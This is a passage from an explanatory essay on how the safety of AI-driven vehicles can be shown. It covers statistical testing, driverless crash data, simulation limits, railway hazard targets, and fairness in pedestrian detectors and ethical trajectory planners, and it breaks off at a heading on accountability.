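NASA researchers at Langley concluded that, since nobody can measure such reliability, developers should use the most rigorous methods available, above all mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But a pedestrian detector has no complete specification to prove it against. IEC 61508 has not resolved the difficulty either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but states elsewhere that such testing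 can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### What a clean run assumes

The 3/n rule is valid only if the trials resemble actual use. Similarly, the National Academies committee says that safety arguments in general hold only while a system operates in conditions like those its designers considered. Suppose the shuttle's camera system misses one person in 1,000 after dark and nobody by day. If only 1% of the 60,000 test encounters take place after dark, the system has a better than even chance of completing the test without missing anyone. In winter, when a third of encounters may be after dark, it would miss one person in 3,000 overall, nearly seven times the permitted rate.

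Conditions also have to stay the same. If a town allows electric scooters or changes its street lighting, encounters from before the change are weaker evidence of the shuttle's performance. And somebody has to notice every failure. If the camera system misses a man who steps back onto the pavement, the shuttle drives on and its log may contain nothing unusual.

Finally, the rule assumes that the system tested is the system in use. When engineers retrain a network to recognise snow-covered signs, they may change all its internal weights, and it could start to miss a sign it used to detect. Strictly, the count then goes back to zero, because the 15,000 clean approaches are evidence about the old network.

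The engineers can recover some of the evidence by running the new network on the old recordings. This works fairly well for a sign detector, because changing the network wouldn't have changed the images. It works less well for driving software, because if the new version brakes earlier, the cyclist behind reacts differently, and the recording doesn't contain that reaction. Old recordings also become weaker evidence once engineers have used them to correct the network, since good results may only show that it has learned those particular scenes.

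### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to test some of these claims. Waymo, the largest American operator to publish its mileage, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

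The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
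| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes rather than three, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The evidence has grown quickly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed Waymo study, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. It also found 85% fewer serious crashes, though Waymo cautioned at the time that this figure rested on few events.

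Waymo has a stake in these results, so outside checks matter. The best recent one is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the driverless mileage, because no national rule requires operators to report it.

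The researchers' main difficulty was that Waymo must report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. All three researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, which left 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and their result broadly agrees with Waymo's own.

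The same study included too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show whether Waymo was safer for either group. One pedestrian crash gave a ratio of 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. Three cyclist crashes gave a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures, from over five times the distance, make the first more likely, although they count only crashes with injuries.

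Deaths remain the largest gap in the evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but the human drivers in their study were involved in only 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious crashes but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but they would support RAND's claim only if nobody had died. They also exclude freeways, which RAND's national rate includes.

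The type of comparison also matters. About half of the Waymo cars in the insurance institute's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by a similar amount. In a 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

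These figures are averages over every version of the software Waymo has used. The company pools the versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it can't show that next month's release is safe. If a fleet drove 5 million miles a week, a single release would need about a year to cover 275 million miles, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long. For new releases, Waymo relies on a separate safety case, which includes simulation.

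The results also don't apply to other companies' cars or to driving in snow, which is rare where Waymo operates. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have. More miles of driving can't settle whether the average driver is the right benchmark, because that is a policy choice.

### Simulation

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, but the simulated world differs from the real one. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates the possible error into parts. One is sampling error, which comes from running too few scenarios and shrinks with more runs. More runs don't reduce the error that arises if the simulated system behaves differently from the real one, or if the simulated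 surroundings contain the wrong situations or the right ones in the wrong proportions.

Suppose that in simulation the shuttle fails to detect one pedestrian in 100,000, five times better than its limit of one in 20,000. Suppose also that one real pedestrian in 20,000 carries a large mirror, that the camera system always misses these people, and that nobody thought to simulate them. The true miss rate is then six in 100,000, which is over the limit of five in 100,000. Another billion simulated runs without mirrors would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

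Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correct the estimated failure rate for the change. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but it doesn't add situations the simulator leaves out, such as people carrying mirrors.

Reconstructions of real crashes avoid part of the problem. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people today, but weak evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make, since human crashes don't include any.

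### Evidence from before the test

The 3/n calculation leaves out everything the engineers knew before testing began. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of a paper that revisited RAND's problem, argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to trust it. The paper examines how far driving increases the confidence developers already have. Bayesian statistics provides a way to calculate this.

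Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the sign detector misses only one sign in 50,000, and think that otherwise it misses one in 1,000. The worse detector would have a 5% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss, while the better one would have a 94% chance. After 3,000 approaches without a miss, the engineers can therefore be 99.4% sure that they have the better detector. This takes a fifth of the trials that the 3/n rule requires.

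The saving depends heavily on what the engineers believed at the start. If they thought a bad detector would overlook one sign in 3,000, which is still over the limit, the same clean run of 3,000 approaches would raise their confidence only from 90% to 96%. If they had also started at 50%, they would end at 72%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to handle an expert's doubt about a failure-rate claim. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and has no view about the remaining 1%, the worst case is a 1% chance that the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as about one in 100. To bring it near one in 10,000, the expert's doubt would also have to be about one in 10,000, and few people can honestly be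 99.99% sure of anything about a new learned component.

Bayesian methods are still useful, mainly because they require developers to state their assumptions. An inspector can ask why the engineers started at 90% confidence and how the result would change if they had started at 50%. The methods are most convincing when the initial confidence comes from evidence that others can examine, such as the record of an earlier version and a careful comparison with the new one.

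### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a fleet will record them sooner. One measure of a near miss is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Two seconds is comfortable, a tenth of a second is alarming, and anything below zero means a collision. Researchers collect the smallest values from many periods of driving and fit a curve to them using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. They then use the curve to estimate how often the value should fall below zero, even if their data include no crashes.

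He and colleagues warn that real data often don't meet the conditions of the theory, and that errors in fitting the curve carry over into the estimate. The method also assumes that crashes are a more extreme version of near misses. That is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, because a crash happens when a short gap becomes too short, but a learned component can fail more abruptly. If the shuttle stops two metres from every pedestrian it detects and doesn't brake at all for those it misses, its record may look excellent until it hits somebody. A rise in near misses is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low count doesn't prove that the system is safe, because it may still have a rare blind spot.

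### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues want to combine several of these methods in what they call provable probabilistic safety. They consider it unrealistic to prove that a car or a household robot will never fail, so they want developers to prove that its overall failure rate is below a stated limit, then lower the limit as the system improves.

Their plan divides the situations a system may meet into two groups. For the simpler ones, developers would prove mathematically that the system is always safe. For the rest, they would estimate the failure rate from samples and add an upper bound for each source of error:

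simulated failure rate + sampling error + error in the simulated system + error in the simulated surroundings < limit

This formula is useful because it makes developers account for errors that an ordinary simulation report can leave out. The shuttle has a limit of 5 in 100,000 and a simulated miss rate of 1 in 100,000, so the three errors together would have to stay below 4 in 100,000.

However, the team still needs a trustworthy bound for the last term. It would have to know that the pedestrians it had overlooked and the camera misses, such as people with mirrors, together make up no more than a few in 100,000. It could learn this by watching a very large number of real pedestrians, but that would bring back much of the testing it hoped to avoid. The difficulty would be far greater for a limit of 10⁻⁹. He and colleagues acknowledge that no general method for measuring these errors exists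 yet, and that without one nobody can be sure how the approach will perform in practice. For now, it is a research programme that could help people make more honest claims about simulation.

### Railway targets that nobody can verify

Engineers may reasonably ask whether to set a very strict target if no method can confirm that a system meets it. The question has come up in railway signalling, where strict numerical targets are routine. *Missing the Mark?* (Gabler and Hiremath, 2024), a paper from an Australian consultancy, examines what happens to these targets when part of the system uses AI.

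Signalling engineers start from a tolerable hazard rate, which is the maximum acceptable number of hazards per hour, and divide it among the equipment. In one of the paper's examples, the system is allowed to fail to detect a train at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. It contains 70 units, such as axle counters, so each can be allowed to fail about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. For electronic hardware, engineers can check whether a unit meets this limit using published failure rates for resistors and transistors, but they have no such tables for a neural network.

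Integrity levels don't supply the missing evidence. The railway software standard EN 50128 requires source code that people can read, understand and test, a requirement a deep network can't meet. The newer EN 50716 marks AI as "not recommended" for such systems. Accident figures can't supply the evidence either, because a new technology has none before it is introduced.

An error in the paper also shows how easily the units go wrong. In its hypothetical example, a train reads marker boards with a camera and may misread a board at most 0.001% of the time in any third of a second. The paper equates this with about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour because it divides by 10,800, the number of thirds of a second in an hour, when it should multiply. With a board always in view, the correct rate would be about 0.1 failures an hour, more than 100 million times higher.

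Gabler and Hiremath nevertheless want to keep the targets. They argue that a railway still needs to know how much risk it will tolerate, whatever technology it uses, and they would add testable targets for the AI. For example, software that chooses routes for trains might be required to send at most one unsafe request per 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours (about four months) of continuous running without an unsafe request would support the claim that it meets this target.

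The AI software sends its requests to an interlocking, a conventional system that rejects conflicting routes. One unsafe request in 1,000 hours would be far too often if the software controlled the points directly. If the interlocking wrongly accepted one unsafe request in a million, and its errors were independent of the AI's, an unsafe route would occur about once in a billion hours. The engineers could test the AI's rate of unsafe requests and rely on established methods for the interlocking.

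The best argument for setting a target that nobody can verify directly is that it can still change the design. A team that takes a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ seriously will realise that it could never demonstrate that figure for a neural network, and will move the critical decision to something simpler. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* similarly recommends that designers of aircraft computers keep the number of interacting parts small enough for someone to analyse the reliability of the whole system.

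Such designs have drawbacks. Gabler and Hiremath consider switching off the route-setting software after repeated unsafe requests, but point out that human controllers would then have to take over, which may not be safer. A protection system that stops trains for obstacles that aren't there can also create danger, for instance by stranding passengers in a tunnel.

The argument is weaker when no simpler system can check the AI. An interlocking can identify conflicting routes but can't detect a person standing on the track. For a camera used to detect people, a limit of 10⁻⁹ could still lead the railway to fence the line or run the trains more slowly. Printing the same figure on the camera's certificate would be misleading, because readers would take it for a test result.

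## Fairness as the distribution of risk

A failure rate is an average over everyone a system encounters, so it can hide large differences between people. If one in 100 pedestrians the shuttle encounters uses a wheelchair, the camera system could miss one wheelchair user in 200 and nobody else, and still meet its limit of one missed pedestrian in 20,000. Few people would call that fair, but "fair" can mean at least three things here, and a vehicle can be fair in one sense and unfair in the others.

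### Equal errors, equal harm and fair trade-offs

The easiest meaning to test is equal miss rates. For a group g, the miss rate is

m(g) = people in the group whom the system missed ÷ all people in the group who were in view

Two groups A and B get equal treatment in this sense if m(A) = m(B), or in practice if the difference stays below a stated tolerance. A team can measure this difference from labelled images before the shuttle carries passengers.

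Equal exposure to harm concerns who gets hurt. A person's yearly risk from missed detections is roughly

h(g) = e(g) × m(g) × v(g)

where e is how often members of the group step into a vehicle's path in a year and v is the chance that a missed person is injured. Fairness then requires h(A) = h(B). The shuttle's two designers who both signed up to fairness disagreed about exactly this. Suppose that nine out of ten people on foot get out of the way when the camera system misses them, but only half of wheelchair users do. With equal miss rates, the shuttle would hit wheelchair users five times as often per encounter. To equalise the collisions, the system could miss only one wheelchair user in 100,000, compared with one in 20,000 people on foot.

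A fair trade-off concerns individuals in a single situation. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts risk from the cyclist to its own passenger and the other driver. For each possible manoeuvre u, person i faces a risk

Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) × Hᵢ(u)

where p is the probability of a collision and H is how badly it would hurt that person. The fair manoeuvre is the one with the lowest value of some function F(R₁(u), …, Rₙ(u)). The ethical disagreement is about F. If F adds up the risks, the car minimises expected harm and ignores who bears it. If F is the largest single risk, the car protects whoever is worst off, even when the total rises.

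### Why statistical criteria conflict

In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and independently Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that several popular criteria of statistical fairness generally can't all hold at once. Their results bear on tools such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions for risk scores. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. People who reoffend should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have the same base rate (the share who reoffend) or the tool predicts perfectly.

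Chouldechova's version, for a tool that simply flags people as high risk, needs only a little arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, q the share of flagged people who do reoffend, m the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and f the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Counting the people in each category gives

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same q and m but a different p, their f must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

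A tool that predicts reoffending can treat two groups equally by some measures and unequally by another, even if nobody made a mistake in building it. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 350 people correctly and 150 wrongly, so 30% of the 500 people who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged. In the second, it flags 140 correctly and 60 wrongly, so only 7.5% of the 800 who do not reoffend are wrongly flagged.

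This theorem hardly applies to pedestrian detectors. Everyone in the test is a pedestrian, so the base rate is 100% in every group. A false alarm, such as braking for a shadow, doesn't belong to any group because nobody is there. For this reason, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) leaves measures based on false alarms out of its study of detectors. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector with equal miss rates.

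Software that predicts whether pedestrians will step into the road can miss the same share of children and adults yet brake needlessly more often for children. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 children at the kerb step into the road, but only 20 of every 1,000 adults. The software predicts 90% of these steps in both groups, and half of its warnings are correct in each. It then brakes needlessly for 10% of the children who stay on the pavement and about 2% of the adults who do. That inequality seems acceptable because a needless stop usually causes only a jolt, although it can endanger a cyclist close behind, whereas a child the software misses may be killed. When errors differ this much in severity, equalising the rate of the more dangerous one across groups should come first.

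For the detector itself, the main conflict is between equal miss rates and equal harm. If two groups differ in how often they are exposed or how easily they are hurt, the detector can satisfy both only by coincidence or by missing nobody. Equal harm is closer to what people care about, but it is a poor requirement for a camera. The camera's designers don't control how often children run into the road, and strict equality would allow a higher miss rate for people who seldom go out. It is better to set a ceiling on the risk to each group and derive each group's permitted miss rate from it. This repeats, for each group, the calculation that produced the shuttle's 99.995% figure.

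### Adults gain, children lose

Consider an invented example in which a city replaces its human-driven taxis with automated ones. Injuries per billion kilometres driven change as follows.

| Pedestrians injured | Human drivers | Automated taxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 | 45 | −50% |
| Children | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

A regulator would approve the taxis under an overall target of 70 injuries but reject them under a rule that no group may end up worse off.

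Other fairness rules can favour the change even though it raises the children's risk. Suppose that one pedestrian in five is a child. Before the change, the average adult faced 2.25 times the risk of the average child. Afterwards, the average child faces a third more risk than the average adult. The gap between the groups has shrunk, so the new taxis are fairer under a rule that risk should be more equal. They are also fairer under a rule that protects the worst-off group, because the children's new risk is lower than the adults' old one. The change is less fair only when the children's new risk is compared with their own earlier risk.

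The case for the overall target is that rejecting the taxis spares five children per billion kilometres but leaves 45 more adults injured, which would have to be justified to those adults. The case for the group rule is that the children get nothing in return for their extra risk. Nobody asked them whether they accept it, and they can't stay off the road as easily as a taxi passenger can choose another taxi.

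Age is an unusual case, though, because today's children become adults. A child who faces somewhat more risk for ten years and half the risk for the next fifty may well gain over a lifetime. The same figures would be much harder to justify if the extra risk fell on people with darker skin or a lifelong disability, because they would never join the group that benefits.

The group rule has its own weaknesses. It treats the present distribution of injuries as the proper baseline, although nobody chose that distribution for being fair. Its results also depend on how the regulator draws the groups. With enough subdivisions by age, sex, disability and district, nearly every new vehicle would make some group worse off and so fail the rule.

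The group rule seems better used as a reason to demand changes than as an automatic veto. Suppose the manufacturer could lower the detection threshold, which would bring child injuries back to ten but cause enough sudden braking to raise adult injuries to 50. A regulator who looked at the groups as well as the total would insist on this change, even though the total would still be 60. If the manufacturer could show that every remedy would cause far more injuries than it prevented, the regulator might reasonably accept the increase in child injuries, much as ALARP allows an operator to refuse a grossly disproportionate precaution.

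### How small groups hide

The regulator would also detect the adults' gain much sooner than the children's loss. Suppose the taxis drive a billion kilometres and injure 15 children. If the true rate were still ten per billion kilometres, 15 or more injuries would occur by chance about one time in 12. The 95% interval around the observed 15 runs from about 8 to 25, so the data are compatible with a small improvement or with more than twice as many injuries as before.

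The fleet would have to drive about 3.9 billion kilometres to give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly nine times the driverless distance Waymo had reported by June 2026. The halving of adult injuries would be detectable after about 250 million kilometres. For most of the time in between, the manufacturer could correctly say that its taxis had significantly reduced injuries and that there was no significant evidence of harm to children, even though children were worse off.

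The burden of proof therefore matters a lot. Small groups get little protection if critics have to show that such a group is worse off, but a manufacturer that has to show that no group is worse off may never be able to, even with an excellent vehicle. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 20 independent groups and no real change in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significantly worse off at the 5% level.

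One option is to measure detector errors, which are more common than injuries. They occur in ordinary street scenes, so a few thousand labelled images can reveal a gap between groups that might take years to appear in casualty figures.

### Tests of pedestrian detectors

Researchers have tested detectors in this way since at least 2019. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that several leading models were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin (types 4 to 6 on dermatology's six-step Fitzpatrick scale). *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared 33 detection methods and found that 27 missed children more often than adults. The average miss rate for children was 1.3 times the rate for adults. Most of those methods are no longer used.

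*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of pedestrian detectors by age and skin tone. The researchers ran eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes recorded by vehicles. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adult or child, and a third settled disagreements. One collection already had skin-tone labels. A detector succeeded if the box it drew around a person overlapped sufficiently with the box a human had drawn.

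The paper's title reflects its first version, which reported that the detectors missed people with darker skin 7.52 percentage points more often. The latest version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaces that figure with a gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The original average came almost entirely from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. In the latest version, the large gaps for YOLOX and RetinaNet are gone, and in dry weather both miss slightly fewer people with darker skin than with lighter skin.

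The new figure doesn't prove that detectors treat skin tones equally either. The test included 789 people with darker skin and 2,724 with lighter skin, all from the same collection. For a detector that misses about 30% of people, the difference in miss rates between groups of this size is uncertain by about 3.6 percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

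The result for children is much firmer. In the latest version, the eight detectors missed on average 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. The average detector would fail even the lenient four-fifths rule, because it detects children at only 74% of the rate for adults. The sample included only 591 children against 19,524 adults, but a gap of 20 points is far too large for that to explain. The researchers also discarded up to 80% of the adults at random and found that the gap barely moved, so the imbalance didn't create it, although this test adds no information about children because it uses the same 591 each time.

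A small sample can make an unfair detector look fair. The average age gap was 21.6 points in the rain and 21.3 in the dry, but in the rain the gap was no longer significant for three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, but the detectors were no fairer in the rain. There were too few children in the rainy images to establish a significant gap for these three detectors. The miss rates for children in the rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the images contained only about 20 children.

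A detector can also look fairer than another while missing more people in every group. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and about 5% of adults, a ratio of five to one. PRNet missed 61% of children and about 44% of adults, a ratio of 1.4 to one. PRNet looks fairer on both the ratio and the difference (17 points against 21), but Faster R-CNN would be the better choice for both groups. A requirement for equal miss rates therefore also needs a limit on each group's miss rate. Otherwise, a team could meet the requirement by making its detector worse for adults.

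Children are harder to detect at least partly because they look smaller in the image, and Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians in general tend to have smaller boxes. Knowing this helps engineers find a remedy, such as a sharper camera, but the gap can still harm children, since they are smaller than adults. Size also affects how to test. The study counted anyone at least 50 pixels tall, at any distance, but a test for the shuttle should check whether the camera system reports a child before the last 11 metres, where even a small child fills a good part of the picture.

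These miss rates also come from off-the-shelf research models tested on single images, whereas a vehicle gets many images of each person. They show which groups this kind of technology tends to miss more often, but not what share of children a commercial driverless car fails to notice.

The newer study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined posture instead of labelling age or skin tone. Software can work out posture from the position of the joints, so the study could cover 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The eight detectors it tested tended to miss people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side is worrying because they are often crossing the road. Detection fell more when the hips, knees and ankles were hidden, as they are behind a parked car, than when the head was hidden.

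With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the researchers also reported Cohen's h, which measures the size of the difference between two proportions regardless of sample size. The most accurate detector, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest posture gaps, so accuracy and fairness don't have to conflict. High accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness, though, because in Li and colleagues' test the same type of detector was among the most accurate and still missed about 27% of children, compared with 5% of adults.

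A vehicle that detects everyone equally well can still treat people unequally when it decides whom to give way to. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem in vehicles driven by large language models.

### A planner that shares out risk

A trajectory planner is the software that chooses a vehicle's path over the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one that explicitly weighs the risk to each person. The planner generates many possible paths, estimates everyone's risk on each, and discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, if a safer one exists. From the rest, it picks the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and travel time. If no path is acceptable, it considers risk alone.

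Each person's risk is pᵢ × Hᵢ from the formula for a fair trade-off. The probability pᵢ comes from a neural network that predicts where others will move. The harm Hᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a statistical model fitted to American crash records, and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The model distinguishes people inside vehicles from those outside, but age and sex were deliberately left out.

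For each path, the planner then combines four ethical principles in one cost:

J_risk = w_B × (J_B − J_R) + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M

| Term | How the planner calculates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | The average of all the risks Rᵢ | Keeps overall risk low |
| Equality, J_E | The average difference in risk between two people, over all pairs | Avoids loading the risk onto one person |
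| Worst-off, J_M | The greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 | Avoids the worst injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, J_R | The sum of rᵢ × Rᵢ, where rᵢ is between 0 and 1 | Gives less weight to people who caused the danger |

Suppose path A gives a car's passenger a risk of 1 in a million and a cyclist 5 in a million, while path B gives both 4 in a million. Path A has the lower average risk, 3 against 4, but the two people's risks differ by 4, compared with 0 on path B. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and nobody is to blame, weighting average risk and equality equally gives A a cost of 3 + 4 = 7 and B a cost of 4, so the car takes B. If equality gets only a fifth of the weight of average risk, A's cost falls to 3.8 and the car takes A. The choice changes when the weight on equality passes a quarter. A programmer who raises it from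 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore deciding that the passenger should accept four times the risk to reduce the cyclist's by a fifth.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the terms have different scales. With a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0005, while the worst-off term, which ignores probability, is 0.5 before the exponent γ is applied. The exponent is there to shrink this term, and γ = 10 reduces it to about 0.001. So γ acts as another ethical weight, although it looks like a technical setting.

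The responsibility term, J_R, is meant to give less protection to someone who, say, deliberately runs in front of the car because it is bound to stop. The planner also assigns some responsibility to drivers just because their vehicles are heavy. Geisslinger and colleagues give J_B and J_R the same weight to ensure that the car never seeks a higher risk for a responsible person without any benefit. But the printed formulas divide only J_B by the number of road users. With five people in the scene, the risk to a person with r = 0.5 is multiplied by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so those two terms would reward the car for endangering that person. Dividing both terms by the number of people removes the problem. An inspector could find this error because the ethics are written as a formula.

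The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one that accounted only for the car's own risk and a standard one that didn't account for risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was clearly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

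This is encouraging, but the risks were estimated with the same model that the planner used to minimise them. The collisions that occurred in the simulation are a more independent check, and they showed weaker results. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to simplified risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

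The main objection is that no experiment can determine the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues agree. They set neither the weights nor the maximum acceptable risk, and they say that a social consensus among all road users should determine both. They also raise the possibility of letting a car's users choose, and plan to study what users prefer. User choice would be a poor substitute for consensus, because the cyclist has no access to the settings and, according to research they cite, passengers have an incentive to pick a car that protects them whatever the consequences for others.

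Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, criticise such planners for needing careful tuning and rules fixed in advance. Their own system learns by trial and error to maximise driving performance while keeping the accumulated ethical risk, of the same kind, below a limit. It adjusts the penalty for risk automatically during training. They report less ethical risk than with the methods they compared it to. However, the system didn't have to predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, because it received their recorded paths with some random error added. Designers also still have to make an ethical choice, but they make it when they define the risk and set its limit instead of when they choose its weight.

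The best defence of these planners is that every vehicle distributes risk anyway. A car that passes cyclists closely to save time trades their safety for speed, even if nobody wrote that trade-off down, and explicit weights at least give the cyclists something to dispute. But no weighting can help a person the vehicle hasn't detected, because that person has no Rᵢ in the formula. If the camera misses children more often than adults, a planner that treats everyone it detects fairly will still hit children more often.

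### Advice, data and attitudes

Unequal risk could also come from software that doesn't control a vehicle, such as chatbots that give travel advice. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) put 5,760 questions to four small models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question began with one of 12 self-descriptions that varied in age, gender, race and whether the person lived in a city. The questions covered cycling and walking safety, public transport, driving in bad weather, and congestion pricing. Two other models graded every answer from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, such as caution and practical usefulness.

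The researchers then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the grades for different self-descriptions were. This distance is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one set of grades into another. The average distance was largest for congestion pricing (1.96) and smallest for bad weather. Self-described nonbinary teenagers from minorities in cities got more language about equity, and older white women in the countryside got more advice specific to their area, in both cases by 0.42 points.

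It is hard to say whether any of this is unfair. Someone in the countryside may need different advice, and Rafe and Das explicitly set no standard for fair advice. Part of each distance is also noise, because two batches of 30 answers to the same person would differ. The two graders also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.42 for caution, 0.13 for equity language and below 0 for technical detail.

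The audit also compared three sets of artificial crash records, which planners can use in place of real ones, with 110,001 real fatal crashes in the United States. A method based on decision trees got the weather, lighting, location and injury severity wrong because it produced too many typical crashes and too few unusual ones. A city that planned its street lighting from such records could neglect the people who walk where unusual crashes happen. The audit tested older statistical methods, so the result doesn't show how records written by a language model would compare.

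Rafe and Das combined both parts with a survey of 4,538 Americans' attitudes to AI into a single risk index, and sorted the 16 pairs of topic and model into five tiers. When they varied the weights, 75% of the pairs changed tier on average, so they advise against using the tiers for regulation. Bad weather came out as the riskiest of the four topics, even though it was the one on which the models treated people most alike. This is probably because the method rescales each signal to run from 0 to 1 before combining them, which makes small differences between people look as large as big ones.

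Despite its title, the audit doesn't establish who bears the risk. It records no injuries linked to advice, and nobody has shown that pedestrians who received less cautious answers were more likely to be hit. To find out, researchers would have to follow what people did with the advice, and they would face the same shortage of cases as the regulator counting injured children.

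## Accountability and what can be checked about it

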